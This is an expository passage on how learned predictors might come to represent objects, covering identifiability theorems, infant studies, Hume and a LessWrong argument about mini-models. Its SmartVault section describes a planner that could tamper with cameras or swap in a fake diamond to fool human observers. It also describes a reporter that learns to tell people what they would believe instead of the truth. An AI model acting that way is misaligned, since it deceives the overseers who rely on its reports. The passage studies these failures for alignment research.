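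Further assumptions can restore identifiability, and Hyvärinen and colleagues review several. It can help if the learner also observes a label that the sources' behavior depends on, such as which experiment a recording comes from, or if each latent can affect only a few of the observed variables. In video, the way each source depends on its own past can remove the rotation ambiguity. Even Hyvärinen and Pajunen found a unique solution, up to a rotation, for two sources mixed by an angle-preserving map, given some other conditions. But such results recover the latents only if the data came from latents of the assumed kind. Many assume independent sources, and a strawberry and a bowl are not independent, because people keep strawberries in bowls.

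Locatello and colleagues also trained 12,600 models on seven sets of still images, using six methods designed to separate factors, each at six strengths and from 50 random starting points. The random starting point and the tuning mattered more than the choice of method. Some models separated the factors well, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify those models without labels for the true factors.

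### A vault, a predictor and a reporter

Labels seem the obvious remedy. If people know where the ball or the diamond is in some frames, they can train a readout on those frames and use it on the rest. Christiano and colleagues examined this idea with the SmartVault, their example of a diamond in a vault monitored by cameras.

A planner chooses actions that the predictor forecasts will produce a video that looks good to people, so it might choose actions that swap the diamond for a fake. To catch this, the designers add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

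They train the reporter on cases where people are sure of the answer. In these cases a weak AI operates the vault, so any tampering is clumsy enough to be obvious, and human labellers answer the questions by watching the video.

To see what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues assume that both the predictor and the labeller reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The predictor fills in the nodes for the first part of the video and the actions, infers probabilities for all its other nodes, and outputs the second part of the video. The labeller sees the actions and both parts of the video, and infers the values of the nodes in a different net. One of the labeller's nodes might be the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor may have no such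 node, and might instead have one for every point in space, recording what is there.

The designers want the reporter to be a direct translator. It searches the predictor's nodes for the points that contain diamond, checks which of the human options they fall under, and answers accordingly. But training might instead produce a human simulator, which takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, runs a copy of the labeller's inference on them, and gives the answer the labeller would give.

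| Case | Labeller's answer to "Is the diamond there?" | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief carries it off in plain view | no | no | no |
| Glare makes the labeller think the pedestal is empty | no | yes | no |
| A thief leaves a fake that no labeller could detect | yes | no | yes |

If the training data contain only cases like the top two rows, both reporters get every answer right, so they fit the data equally well. If the data also contain labelling mistakes, as in the third row, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces them. The two reporters give different answers about the undetectable fake, which is the case the designers wanted a reporter for.

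Better labels help only up to a point. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software, and a human operator secretly exploits one of them, then labels the video truthfully. An observer who checked for only three others would miss the tampering, so a reporter that copies the observer now gets the answer wrong. A reporter that searched the human model more thoroughly, checking all hundred weaknesses, would get it right, but would still miss an attack that relied on physics unknown to humans.

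Since we can't tell the reporters apart by their answers, Christiano and colleagues consider penalising complexity. This favours the direct translator only if the predictor's ontology is close enough to the human one. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person sees the world, and its complexity depends on that model alone. The translator needs only to locate a few human concepts in the predictor's net, but its complexity grows with the distance between the two ontologies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the human model takes 5 million bits to write down and that each layer between human concepts and the predictor's adds 2 million bits to the translator. If the predictor models the world as rigid bodies, one layer down, the translator takes 2 million bits and is the simpler reporter. With molecules it takes 4 million and is still simpler. With atoms it takes 6 million,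 so the human simulator is simpler and the penalty selects the wrong reporter.

Penalising computing time looks more promising. The predictor has already inferred what happened, so the translator can look up the result, while the simulator has to do its own inference from the video. But looking things up in a net of, say, 10¹³ nodes may also be slow, and the inference needed for the training questions may be fairly easy. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that a clever set of questions would make the translator reliably faster.

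They also considered penalizing the reporter for using results that come late in the predictor's calculation. The predicted video comes last, so a simulator that needs the whole video would get the largest penalty. But suppose a thief first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond forever, and only then decides whether to steal it. The predictor can then work out what a person watching will believe before it works out whether the theft takes place. A reporter that stops at that point avoids the penalty for using later results, but its answer can be wrong.

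These are all worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails, so we can't infer from their counterexamples how often real training would produce a human simulator. In 2021 Christiano estimated a chance of perhaps 50% that some method works even in the worst case.

### Whether simplicity favours objects

One objection is that real predictors are not arbitrary programs. They have limited memory and time, and training tends to find simple solutions. The simplest way to predict a video of a strawberry within those limits is presumably to represent a strawberry.

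Limited computing power does narrow down what a model can contain. A strawberry has about 10²⁴ atoms, and no network can track them individually, but a network can track the strawberry as a single body with a position, an orientation and a velocity. The same limit rules out the giant table of frames and the simulated civilisation.

A preference for short programs might instead favour one that simulates particles, because the laws of physics take much less space to write down than a catalogue of everyday things. Christiano and colleagues use this kind of predictor as a hard case because it's easy to describe but has an enormous number of nodes, so the direct translator has to do a great deal of work. Anyone who appeals to simplicity therefore has to say whether they mean a short program or a fast one, since the two can lead to different ontologies.

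Neither kind of simplicity helps much in choosing between model A and the rotated model B. If the renderer is a neural network, its first layer already multiplies the latents by a table of weights. Rotating the latents only changes the values in that table, so the two models can have the same number of weights and run at the same speed. Engineers often discourage complexity by penalising the sum of the squared weights, but a rotation leaves that sum unchanged. A penalty on the number of connections might favour model A, because each ball's pixels depend on one latent in model A and on two in model B. But that penalty adds a particular assumption about how the world is structured, beyond a general preference for simplicity.

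Locatello and colleagues take much the same position. They accept that a learner's built-in preferences may be enough in practice, but insist that these must suit the data and ask researchers to state them. Their experiment is evidence against relying on the preferences of the six methods they tested. It is weaker evidence about a modern video predictor, which is trained on moving scenes and far more data.

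Even a predictor with limited resources might use efficient variables that people don't recognise. Christiano and colleagues thought a clean mismatch, in which the AI models atoms and people think in terms of solid objects, was less likely than a messy one. They pointed to the large language models of 2021, in which researchers could recognise some internal structures but could not recognise many others.

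### Christiano's objection to the diamond example

Years before the SmartVault, Christiano argued in the comments on Arbital's ontology identification page that maximising diamond is a misleading way to pose the problem. The task sounds so easy that people are tempted to write down a model of the world and specify what a diamond is in it. Christiano thought everyone agreed that this was a dead end for real goals, and thought it almost as obviously a dead end for diamonds. An agent could instead learn what a word refers to from its perceptions, as it would have to when learning a language. Under a new theory of physics, it could relearn what a "programmer" was in the same way it first learned, or its beliefs about what the word referred to would adjust along with its other beliefs.

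Christiano reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently made what seemed to be the same objection. When pressed, researchers at Yudkowsky's institute had fallen back on a subtler, unpublished justification for the problem. Christiano did grant that getting agents to care about things in the real world was a real problem.

The objection is a good argument against hand-written definitions, and it makes AIXI's opacity seem less alarming, since nobody would need to search a program for diamonds by hand. It does not affect the theorems about latent variables, which do not involve goals. It also relies on the agent learning the right referent from examples, and this can go wrong. In the SmartVault example, a reporter trained on human answers about diamonds may learn what people will believe about diamonds. By 2021 Christiano and colleagues were calling ontology identification a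 crucial part of their problem, although they were unsure whether it made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

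## How permanence, continuity and space help prediction

The theorems about scrambled latents apply to separate frames. Video gives a learner more information, because the things it shows keep existing when hidden, move along unbroken paths and have places in one shared space. Each of these is a small predictive pattern, a simple regularity that predicts one aspect of the observations. A predictor that uses these patterns scores better. With some further assumptions, regularities in how things move can also determine which latent variables a model must have.

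### What each pattern saves

Permanence means things go on existing while unobserved. A model with permanence uses the same rule to update an object's state from one frame to the next, whether or not the camera can see the object. The predictor can then apply what it learned from visible balls to hidden ones.

Continuity means that things move along unbroken paths. Suppose a ball is somewhere in a row of 200 pixels. A predictor's surprise at a frame, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability it gave that frame. If all 200 positions are equally likely, the surprise is log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits per frame. If the ball can move at most 5 pixels either way between frames, only 11 positions are possible, and the surprise falls to log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits.

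The spatial pattern is that things have positions in a single three-dimensional layout, and the camera's position determines how that layout appears. Suppose a camera with a focal length of 500 pixels slides 10 centimetres to the left. A strawberry one metre away shifts 50 pixels to the right in the image, and a wall five metres away shifts 10. Once a predictor has stored a distance for each object, it can work out these shifts for any later camera movement.

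Prediction takes even less information when objects are rigid. Day, Arora and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning 3D object-centric representation through prediction* that a few numbers describing how a whole object moves can predict the motion of every visible point on it. If a box has 50 visible points and each could shift independently by up to 5 pixels in each direction, specifying their shifts takes 50 × log₂ 121, or about 346 bits. If the points all shift together, it takes 6.9 bits.

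### A ball behind a screen

Suppose a ball one pixel wide rolls right at 4 pixels a frame, and a screen hides pixels 101 to 140. The camera last records the ball at pixel 98. The ball spends ten frames behind the screen, at pixels 102, 106 and so on up to 138, and reappears at pixel 142.

A predictor that uses only the last frame gets the same input whether a ball is hidden behind the screen or there is no ball. Suppose a ball emerges after 1 in 100 of these empty frames, and is equally likely to emerge at any of the first four pixels beyond the screen. The predictor's best forecast gives each of those pixels a probability of 1 in 400, so its surprise when the ball reappears is log₂ 400, or about 8.6 bits.

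A predictor that keeps track of the ball's position and velocity might give the correct frame a probability of 99% each time the ball reappears, so the surprisal is about 0.01 bits.

A third predictor, between these two, remembers only that a ball is behind the screen, not where it is or how fast it was going. It gives the ball a 1 in 10 chance of emerging in each frame. All three can predict the ball's disappearance from the frame before it, so the totals in the table start after the first hidden frame.

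| What the predictor uses | Surprise when the ball reappears | Total, including the hidden frames |
|---|---|---|
| Last frame only | 8.6 bits | 8.8 bits |
| Memory that a ball is hidden | 5.3 bits | 6.7 bits |
| Position and velocity | 0.01 bits | 0.14 bits |

Permanence alone saves about 2 bits per crossing here, and most of the gain comes from combining it with a steady, continuous path. The gain also depends on the ball reappearing as expected. If somebody catches it behind the screen, the predictor that expected it at pixel 142 has a surprise of 6.6 bits at the empty frame, while the last-frame predictor has almost none. But even if people caught half the balls, the predictor that expects them to reappear would average about 3.5 bits of surprise per ball, against 4.5 for the last-frame predictor.

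### Hume on lasting bodies

In the section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* called *Of scepticism with regard to the senses*, David Hume asked why people believe that bodies go on existing when nobody perceives them. He argued that the senses can't be the source of this belief, because they would have to keep operating after they had stopped. He thought it came from two features of experience, constancy and coherence. Constancy means that things look the same after an interruption. When Hume shuts his eyes and opens them again, the mountains, houses and trees look just as they did before. Coherence means that things that change do so in a regular way. When he returns to his room after an hour, the fire has burned down, just as he has seen other fires do while he watched.

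Hume's example of coherence is similar to the ball behind the screen. He sits facing the fire in an upstairs room, hears the sound of a door behind him and sees a porter come in. In his experience, only doors make that sound, and people need stairs to reach the room. The porter's arrival fits that experience if the door and stairs continued to exist while he wasn't looking, and contradicts it if they didn't. Hume wrote that the regularity among objects is "much greater and more uniform" if we suppose that they last.

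Hume held that habits come from repeated perceptions, so no habit should be more regular than the perceptions that produced it. But he had often heard a door without seeing one, so supposing that an unseen door was there added regularity he had never observed. He suggested that the mind keeps extending a pattern beyond its evidence, like a galley that keeps moving after the rowers stop, but thought this too weak to support the whole belief in lasting objects. He gave more weight to constancy. The mountains look so similar before and after a blink that people take the two perceptions for one, then fill the gap with the "fiction" of something that lasted through it.

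Hume did not think this justified the belief. He held that the objects people ordinarily believe in are their own perceptions, and that perceptions depend on the sense organs. Pressing on one eye, for example, makes everything look double. Although he expected his readers to believe in an external world again within an hour, he concluded that constancy and coherence have no perceivable connection with continued existence.

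A trained predictor avoids the puzzle about habit, because training can adjust its latent variables as well as its links between observations. The doubt about justification remains, because the frames would be the same if the ball ceased to exist behind the screen and an identical one came into existence at pixel 142. But to predict when and where the new ball would appear, a model of that world would have to carry a position and a velocity through the frames in which the ball is hidden. It would need the same latent variables as a model in which the ball persists, and the two would differ only in what those variables represent while the ball is out of sight.

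### What infants expect

Young infants seem to use some of these patterns too. In *Initial knowledge*, the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke (1994) proposed that three principles guide their reasoning about hidden objects. Cohesion means that objects move as connected, bounded units. Continuity means that they move on connected, unobstructed paths, so Spelke's version also rules out one solid object passing through another. Contact means that objects affect each other's motion if and only if they touch. Her earlier list of four principles, in *Principles of Object Perception* (1990), included rigidity.

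The main evidence comes from how long infants look at events. Experimenters repeat an event until the infant loses interest (habituation), then show new events, one of which breaks the rule under study. Longer looking at that event suggests that the infant expected something else. In this literature "surprise" means only heightened attention, as *Developments in young infants' reasoning about occluded objects* makes clear, so looking times don't measure surprise in bits.

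In the best-known design, a screen hinged at its base swings back and forth through 180 degrees like a drawbridge. Once the infant has habituated to this motion, the experimenter puts a box in the screen's path. In the possible event, the screen rises, hides the box and stops when it reaches the box. In the impossible event, the screen keeps going through the space where the box should be. *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985) reports that infants looked longer at the impossible event. *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* (Baillargeon, 1987) reports the same result at four and a half months, and at three and a half months among infants who had habituated quickly.

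The impossible event repeats the full swing that the infants had watched many times, so if they simply preferred new movements, they should have looked longer at the possible event. But an infant who had not tired of the full swing might look longer at the impossible event because it was familiar. The result for the youngest group counts somewhat against the familiarity explanation, because the quick habituators had presumably tired of the swing the most.

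Infants seem less capable when tested by other methods. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000) contrast the drawbridge result with Jean Piaget's often-repeated finding that infants of this age, and even some months older, won't move a cover to get an object they would otherwise reach for. The infants may represent the object but be unable to plan the search, or the looking times may be weaker evidence than they seem.

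A 1973 study by Ball, which Spelke describes, tested whether infants infer contact between objects. Some infants repeatedly watched one object go behind a screen, and then a second object, half-hidden at the far side, began to move. When they later saw a fully visible version in which the first object stopped short of the second, they looked longer than infants who hadn't watched the earlier event. They had apparently inferred a collision that they never saw.

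### Innate or learned

Spelke argued that infants do not learn these principles. One of her two main reasons was that infants don't seem to have the principles a learner would pick up first. In her studies, young infants looked longer at outcomes that broke continuity but not at outcomes that broke inertia, the tendency of things to keep moving smoothly. Yet continuity should be harder to discover, because objects go in and out of view with every eye movement, whereas infants see examples of inertia all the time.

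That is suggestive, but learning might also favour continuity because it is more reliable than smooth motion. Spelke herself notes that no material object ever breaks continuity, while friction and hidden forces constantly disturb smooth motion.

Her other reason is more general. To learn that unsupported objects fall, a child must already be able to tell that the thing that lost its support is the thing that fell. If infants use the same principles to pick out objects and to reason about them, they can't learn those principles by watching objects, because they would already need the principles to pick the objects out.

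Day and colleagues built a neural network that predicts the next frame from two consecutive frames and information about the camera's motion. To make this prediction, it assigns each pixel to an object or the background, and estimates how far away each pixel is and where each object is in space. The network gets no object labels. It learns mainly from errors in the predicted frame, so it can improve how it divides the scene into objects without starting from the right division.

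In a shorter paper, *Learning 3D object-centric representation through prediction with inductive bias of infants* (Day, Arora and colleagues, 2024), the network scored 0.58 on one standard measure of that division, where 1 is a perfect match. The best of five earlier models scored 0.37. The network's depth estimates had a correlation of 0.92 with the true values, but its estimates of object distance had a correlation of only 0.51.

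The designers had built in rules for rigid motion and for how things appear to shift when the camera moves. When they replaced both with networks that had to learn the rules, the model could still divide scenes into objects, though it estimated depth and location less accurately. This shows that prediction can teach a system to pick out objects, which Spelke's general argument seems to rule out. But the model still had other built-in parts, including separate outputs for a limited number of objects and a way to match objects between frames. The result doesn't show that infants learn this way, or that a network without those parts would learn to pick out objects.

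### One thing moves at a time

A learner can also use motion to choose between sets of latents that fit separate frames equally well. For example, rotating the positions s₁ and s₂ of two balls on parallel tracks by 45 degrees could give new latents u and v without changing the probability of any frame. But suppose the learner sees pairs of consecutive frames, and usually only one ball moves between them. If the red ball moves one unit, the step is (1, 0) in the original coordinates and (0.71, 0.71) in the rotated ones, so the rotated model needs two latents to explain a change that the true model explains with one.

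A learner can exploit this by assuming that steps are sparse, meaning that most latents barely change and a few change a lot. For example, it can use a Laplace distribution, in which a step's probability density is proportional to exp(−λ(|Δ₁| + |Δ₂|)), where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in the two latents. The sum |Δ₁| + |Δ₂| is 1 for the true latents and 1.41 for the rotated ones, so with λ = 2, each step of this size takes 1.2 more bits to encode under the rotated model. A Gaussian distribution uses the sum of squares instead, which is 1 for both models (1² + 0² and 0.71² + 0.71²), so it gives the learner no reason to prefer either.

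Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020) proved a theorem based on this idea in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*. In their model, the step Δ that a latent takes between frames has a density proportional to exp(−λ|Δ|^α), which is Gaussian at α = 2, Laplace at α = 1, and sparser as α gets smaller. The theorem assumes that the latents are independent, that different latent values always give different frames, that α is below 2, and that the learner's model has the correct α and λ. If such a model matches the true distribution of pairs of frames, its latents are the true ones, apart from their order and signs.

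To check whether real motion is sparse, Klindt and colleagues measured more than 300,000 changes in the position and size of objects in YouTube and driving videos. An α of about 0.5 fitted best, well below 2, so the motion was sparse, which is one of the theorem's main assumptions. Another is that the factors are independent, but they were not, because an object that moves often changes its apparent size too.

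### Slow and smooth change

An older method, slow feature analysis, relies on slowness alone. Pixel values change quickly as a ball rolls past, but the ball's position changes gradually, so a function of the frame that changes slowly may be tracking something like position. *Slow feature analysis* (Wiskott and Sejnowski, 2002) introduced the method, which searches for such functions. Ruhr University Bochum's *Slow Feature Analysis (SFA)* describes it as minimising each output's average squared rate of change, ⟨(dyᵢ/dt)²⟩. Each output must have mean 0 and variance 1, which rules out constants, and must be uncorrelated with the earlier outputs, which stops the method from finding the same feature twice.

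The method is certain to find the slowest functions in the family it searches, but these may not each describe a separate object. Suppose the red ball's position has an average squared change of 0.01 per frame and the blue ball's has 0.09. The rotated latents u and v each have 0.05, so the method correctly picks the red ball's position first. If both balls had 0.05, every rotation would be equally slow. Even in the first case, the second output may not be the blue ball's position. If the red ball's position is Gaussian and varies smoothly, its square, suitably rescaled, has an average squared change of about 0.02, so the method outputs it before the blue ball's position. Wiskott and Sejnowski found that performance got worse when a network had to learn several invariances at once.

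*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) contains a theorem about what an encoder can learn from smooth motion alone. LeJEPA trains an encoder to give similar outputs for related views, such as consecutive frames, while keeping the outputs as a whole close to a standard Gaussian. The paper assumes that the latent variables z are independent standard Gaussians that change by the rule z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²)η, where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ is between 0 and 1. It proves that, under these assumptions, the best possible encoder outputs the true latents up to a rotation or reflection.

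The reason is that a nonlinear function of a latent is less predictable than the latent itself. If a latent's correlation with its next value, ρ, is 0.9, the correlation is 0.81 for its quadratic component and 0.73 for its cubic one. This difference rules out the percentile-based scrambles that still images allow, but a rotation can still mix the two balls' latents. The paper also proves that, among worlds with independent latents, steady statistics and additive noise, only Gaussian latents guarantee a linear result. This doesn't contradict the theorem about sparse steps, because LeJEPA uses only the squared length of a step, while the sparse model uses the step's whole distribution.

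*Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026) gives a weaker guarantee for models that work on the outputs of an existing vision network. If such a model matches the joint distribution of those outputs over three consecutive frames, and some further conditions hold, it recovers the hidden state up to a reversible transformation. That transformation may still scramble the state.

A leftover rotation does no harm to a planner whose cost function gives the same values in every rotated version of the latents. It does matter for a robot that has to slide a cup to the left without moving the knife beside it, an example from *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026). If one latent mixes the two objects' positions, changing it moves both. The latents' distribution can't reveal the rotation, so *DSReg* uses each latent's footprint, which is the set of observed variables it affects. If the two balls' tracks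 cover 100 pixels each, the true latents have 200 links to pixels in total, while the rotated latents have 400 because each one affects both tracks.

They proved that choosing the rotation with the fewest links recovers the individual latents up to order and sign, provided that no two latents have the same footprint and that effects don't cancel out in special ways. The footprint condition is hard to meet when the observed variables are raw pixels, because two balls that can each roll anywhere in the picture will both affect every pixel at some time, and so have the same footprint. *Where Latents Belong and How They Flow* (2026) adds information about time, which can separate latents that have the same footprint but play different roles in the dynamics, such as one that influences later events and one that only responds to events.

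### From single latents to whole objects

A strawberry has a position, a size and a colour, so a model needs a group of latents, often called a slot, to represent it. In *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) asked when a learner must give each object its own slot. The conditions they found restrict how scenes turn into images but don't require motion.

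Brady and colleagues make two main assumptions. The first is that in any one scene, each pixel depends on at most one slot, though which pixels a slot affects can change as the object moves. The second is that an object's pixels can't be divided into two groups that share no information. To test whether two groups share information, they count the independent ways each group, and the two together, can change when the latents change slightly. If a strawberry can only slide sideways, the pixels of its leaves can change in one way, and so can those of its flesh. Together they can still change in only one way, because the same movement shifts both, so they belong to one object. Two balls that slide separately can change in two ways together, so they are two objects.

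Under these assumptions, a model must have one slot per object if it can convert images to latents and back without loss and each pixel depends on at most one slot. The theorem doesn't determine the order of the slots or how each one encodes its object, and it doesn't require the objects to be independent. In experiments with simple synthetic images, three existing types of model tended to separate objects better when they came closer to meeting the theorem's conditions. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023) later extended the approach to new combinations of familiar objects.

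Real scenes break the theorem's assumptions. A pixel that shows a strawberry through a glass depends on both objects, as does a pixel at the edge of an object that partly hides another. The theorem also assumes that the model has exactly as many latents as the scene, but popular models usually have more.

A further problem is that most identifiability theorems assume that different latents give different images, but two identical balls give the same image if they swap places. Mansouri, Hartford and colleagues (2023) identified this problem in *Object-centric architectures enable efficient causal representation learning*. They found that ordinary methods fail in practice on such scenes, and that a model with slots succeeds when it can compare scenes in which only a few properties have changed.

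### Things that always move together

If two things always move together, a predictor needs only one position to predict both, which takes less information to store than two. Two balls joined by a hidden rod also count as one object by Brady and colleagues' measure. Kellman and Spelke (1983) note that people likewise tend to see two surfaces as connected when the surfaces move together rigidly behind something that hides the space between them. *Object Concepts Emerge from Motion* (2025) uses shared motion as a training signal by grouping pixels that move coherently in video and training a network on the resulting outlines.

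People want a strawberry and its leaves to be represented by a single position. Representing a strawberry and its bowl that way is a mistake that shows only when somebody lifts the strawberry out, and occasional separations may not be enough to correct it. Under the Laplace assumption, the penalty for a step in which both balls move one unit is 2 in the true coordinates but only 1.41 in the rotated ones, where the step becomes (1.41, 0). If every step moves either one ball or both by one unit, the true coordinates have the lower average penalty only when single moves make up more than about 59% of the steps.

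*Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations* (Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio, 2022) shows what a learner can recover in such cases. The learner sees scenes before and after small changes to their latents, which can have any continuous distribution. If each change affects one latent, the learner can recover every latent up to order, scale and a constant shift. If some latents always change as a block, it can separate that block from the other latents, but not the latents within it from each other. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) generalises this kind of result and shows how to predict which latents will stay mixed, given which factors influence which.

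Overlapping blocks can let a learner separate objects that never move alone. Suppose one person always moves the strawberry together with the bowl, and another always moves it with a spoon. If each object has a single position and the learner can tell which changes belong to which pair, Ahuja and colleagues' theorem shows that it can isolate the strawberry's position, because that is the only latent the two pairs share.

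## The argument that deep models reuse small predictive patterns

The theorems about motion help a learner pick out things that a camera can see, such as balls and strawberries. But a predictor that keeps improving may eventually model what those things are made of, and a model of a lake that describes only atoms might have no part that stands for a duck. People seem to avoid this problem, since they learned about atoms and kept their concept of a duck. Q Home, who writes about AI alignment on the forum LessWrong, has proposed an explanation of how people do this and a way to get an AI to do the same.

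### Ducks and atoms

The explanation first appeared in a short post, before two longer ones of February and April 2025 that developed it. In numbered steps, the argument is:

1. People form very small models, each of which predicts one basic aspect of what they observe. Q Home calls these "mini-models".
2. People build their model of everything they observe out of these small models.
3. Their model of everything therefore resembles the basic patterns in their observations.
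4. Because of this resemblance, people can easily find in it the real objects behind their observations.

Suppose somebody watches ducks swimming on a lake. The ducks don't suddenly vanish, they move continuously, and they seem to move in three-dimensional space. Each of these patterns helps to predict what the watcher will see next. The same patterns also help with a deeper theory, because people can imagine atoms as small things that move continuously through space, much as ducks do. Someone who understands both ducks and atoms can then find the duck in the atomic theory, as a cloud of atoms that goes where the duck goes.

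Q Home concludes that reality contains real objects to the extent that deep models of reality resemble models of basic sensory patterns. For the problem of finding objects in a model, a weaker reading is enough. On this reading, people can find ducks in a deep model more easily the more it resembles the models of basic patterns. The literal reading is hard to accept because it makes a duck's reality depend on how somebody models it, and ducks existed before any theory of matter.

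Another commenter suggested that the world contains only "shadows" of things, and that learning from the shadows is the most straightforward way to find models of the things. Q Home replied that predicting one's observations is the most straightforward way to get a world-model, but that it doesn't guarantee anyone can easily identify objects in the model. So besides accurate prediction, the argument needs step 2, which concerns how people build the model, to provide that guarantee.

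### Whether people build theories this way

The looking-time experiments with infants give step 1 some support, though they don't show that infants store each expectation as a separate small model.

The best evidence for step 2 comes from the history of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* lists the billiard-ball model of a gas as a standard example of an analogical model, one that works through relevant similarities between two things. The model treats a gas as a crowd of tiny balls. A ball of mass m and speed v that bounces between two walls a distance L apart hits the right-hand wall once every 2L/v seconds, and its momentum changes by 2mv each time. The average force on the wall is therefore mv²/L. This calculation explains the pressure of a gas whose molecules nobody could see. It fits Q Home's account well because it relies on the same ball coming back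 (permanence) and crossing the gap at a steady speed (continuity).

The encyclopedia's other examples fit less well. One is a hydraulic model of an economy, which represents money as water. The model reuses a familiar pattern, since money, like water, moves without vanishing, but no part of it represents a particular shopkeeper. People may therefore not find everyday objects in a model even when it reuses a pattern they know from everyday life.

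Scientists also give up early patterns. According to Spelke, infants expect objects to affect each other's motion only when they touch. In Newton's theory of gravity, the Earth pulls on the Moon across about 384,000 kilometres of empty space. Newton gave up the expectation of contact but kept permanence and continuity. Q Home's argument would be stronger with a reason why the patterns that locate objects should be the ones that survive, and the duck example doesn't give one.

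Ducks and atoms may instead resemble each other because the molecules of a gas do move, to a good approximation, along continuous paths. People would then have ended up with a duck-like theory of gases because it was accurate, whatever pieces they had started from. In that case, other learners, including AIs, may find the resemblance too, but if it comes from human habits of thought, an AI without those habits may lack it.

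### Whether a good predictor has to

*Convergence Towards World-Models* comes close to claiming that any good learner will reuse patterns, which is a much stronger claim than that humans do. The essay describes world-models as sets of statistical correlations, each of them a building block. Examples include object permanence, the laws of gravity, and the fact that pizza tends to appear half an hour after a friend says it's been ordered.

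The essay represents the environment as a graph where some nodes determine the later values of others. A system reads some nodes and sets others, then receives a score that depends on reward nodes it has no information about. If a reward node is several steps away from the nodes the system can set, other nodes affect the result at every step, and the best action depends on all of them. The system therefore scores higher the more of the graph it has learned. The essay argues that because any system under this kind of pressure can't tell where its score comes from, it will tend to discover as many correlations as it can, whether it is a neural network, an animal species or a corporation.

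This is a reason to expect permanence somewhere in a good learner's model, but not to expect the learner to build its later blocks out of its earlier ones. A model could include permanence, the pizza rule and a theory of matter that resembles neither.

A preference for short models gives a better reason to expect reuse. Suppose a rule for continuous motion takes 500 bits to write down. Writing it out separately for ducks, boats and atoms takes 1,500 bits, while writing it once and referring to it three times, at 20 bits per reference, takes 560. But if atoms move so differently that their exceptions take another 490 bits, the reference and exceptions together take 510 bits, and a separate 500-bit rule for atoms is shorter. A learner that prefers short models will therefore reuse a pattern only where the cases are similar enough for reuse to save bits.

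Even then, the learner may apply the pattern to the wrong variables. Let two ducks have positions r₁ and r₂, and define

c = (r₁ + r₂)/2,  d = r₁ − r₂

Here c is the point halfway between the ducks and d is the arrow from one to the other. Physicists often prefer variables like these for two bodies that attract each other, because they make the equations easier to solve. If both ducks persist and move continuously in three dimensions, then c and d do too. So a learner could build its whole model of the lake from permanence, continuity and space and still have no variable for either duck. Permanence and continuity therefore don't solve the rotation problem. Assuming that things usually move one at a time helps, but that assumption isn't one of the three patterns in the duck example.

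So there is little support for the claim that every good learner will reuse small patterns in a way that keeps objects easy to find. Q Home does not need this claim, because a designer could require an AI to build its model from chosen patterns even if it would not have done so by itself. The designer would then have to accept any resulting loss of accuracy.

### Picking out one chair

Step 4 moves from resemblance to finding objects, and this move depends heavily on what resemblance means. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the philosopher Mary Hesse's distinction between material and formal analogies. Two things have a material analogy when their observable properties are related in similar ways, which people can notice before they have a theory. They have a formal analogy when the same laws apply to both.

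A formal analogy between two systems is not enough to show that an object in one is also in the other. A weight on a spring obeys x″ = −(k/m)x, where x is its position, k the stiffness of the spring and m the mass. The charge q in a simple electrical circuit obeys q″ = −q/(LC), where L and C are fixed properties of the circuit's parts. When k/m = 1/(LC), the two equations are the same and every swing of the weight has a counterpart in the circuit, even though the weight is not in the circuit.

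Suppose an AI has an atomic model of an office, and a programmer wants to find the chair by the window. A search for clouds of atoms that persist and move continuously would turn up every chair, desk and stapler in the room. The programmer could narrow the search by matching each cloud's path to the path of the chair's image on camera. That would still leave the chair without its cushion, the chair with its cushion and, while someone is sitting in it, the chair with that person. A wooden chair also has more than 10²⁶ atoms, and leaving out any one of them gives a slightly different cloud with the same path. Philosophers call this the problem of the many. It doesn't matter to a robot fetching the chair, because moving one of those clouds moves them all, but the robot does need to know whether to bring the cushion.

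The commenter who talked about shadows suggested that, to represent an individual object, a model has to consider it separately from the rest of the world, so that the same object would still make sense in a different situation. For example, a chair is still the same chair in another room without its cushion. Permanence and continuity don't cover what would happen to the object elsewhere. Q Home asked whether the commenter meant this as an objection or as support.

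Q Home later tried to make "resemblance" more exact. In the comments on Q Home's *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* (2025), Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel suggested the Kolmogorov structure function. It is based on describing data, such as a video, in two parts. A program describes a set of possible videos, and an index picks out the actual one. If the set has 2ᵏ members, the index takes k bits. For each limit on the program's length, the function gives the size of the smallest set that includes the video.

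Q Home replied that this concerns only the sets that programs generate and ignores the programs' internal structure, where any objects would be. Given a long video of dogs, one program might work with dog-shaped patches and another with atoms. The structure function could compare how well the two describe the video, but it wouldn't identify which clouds of atoms are the dogs. Q Home's stronger claim was that if a simple program with the right kind of structure describes dog-shaped pixels, then a program with a very similar structure describes the physical things that cause those pixels, unless no such things exist. Finding the dogs in the second program would then be trivial.

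This is the most exact form of the reuse argument, and it has two gaps. Q Home grants that the claim isn't obvious but doesn't prove it, and also doesn't define "similar structure". The only promising lead Q Home found for a definition was agent-based models, which simulate many individual things that follow simple rules.

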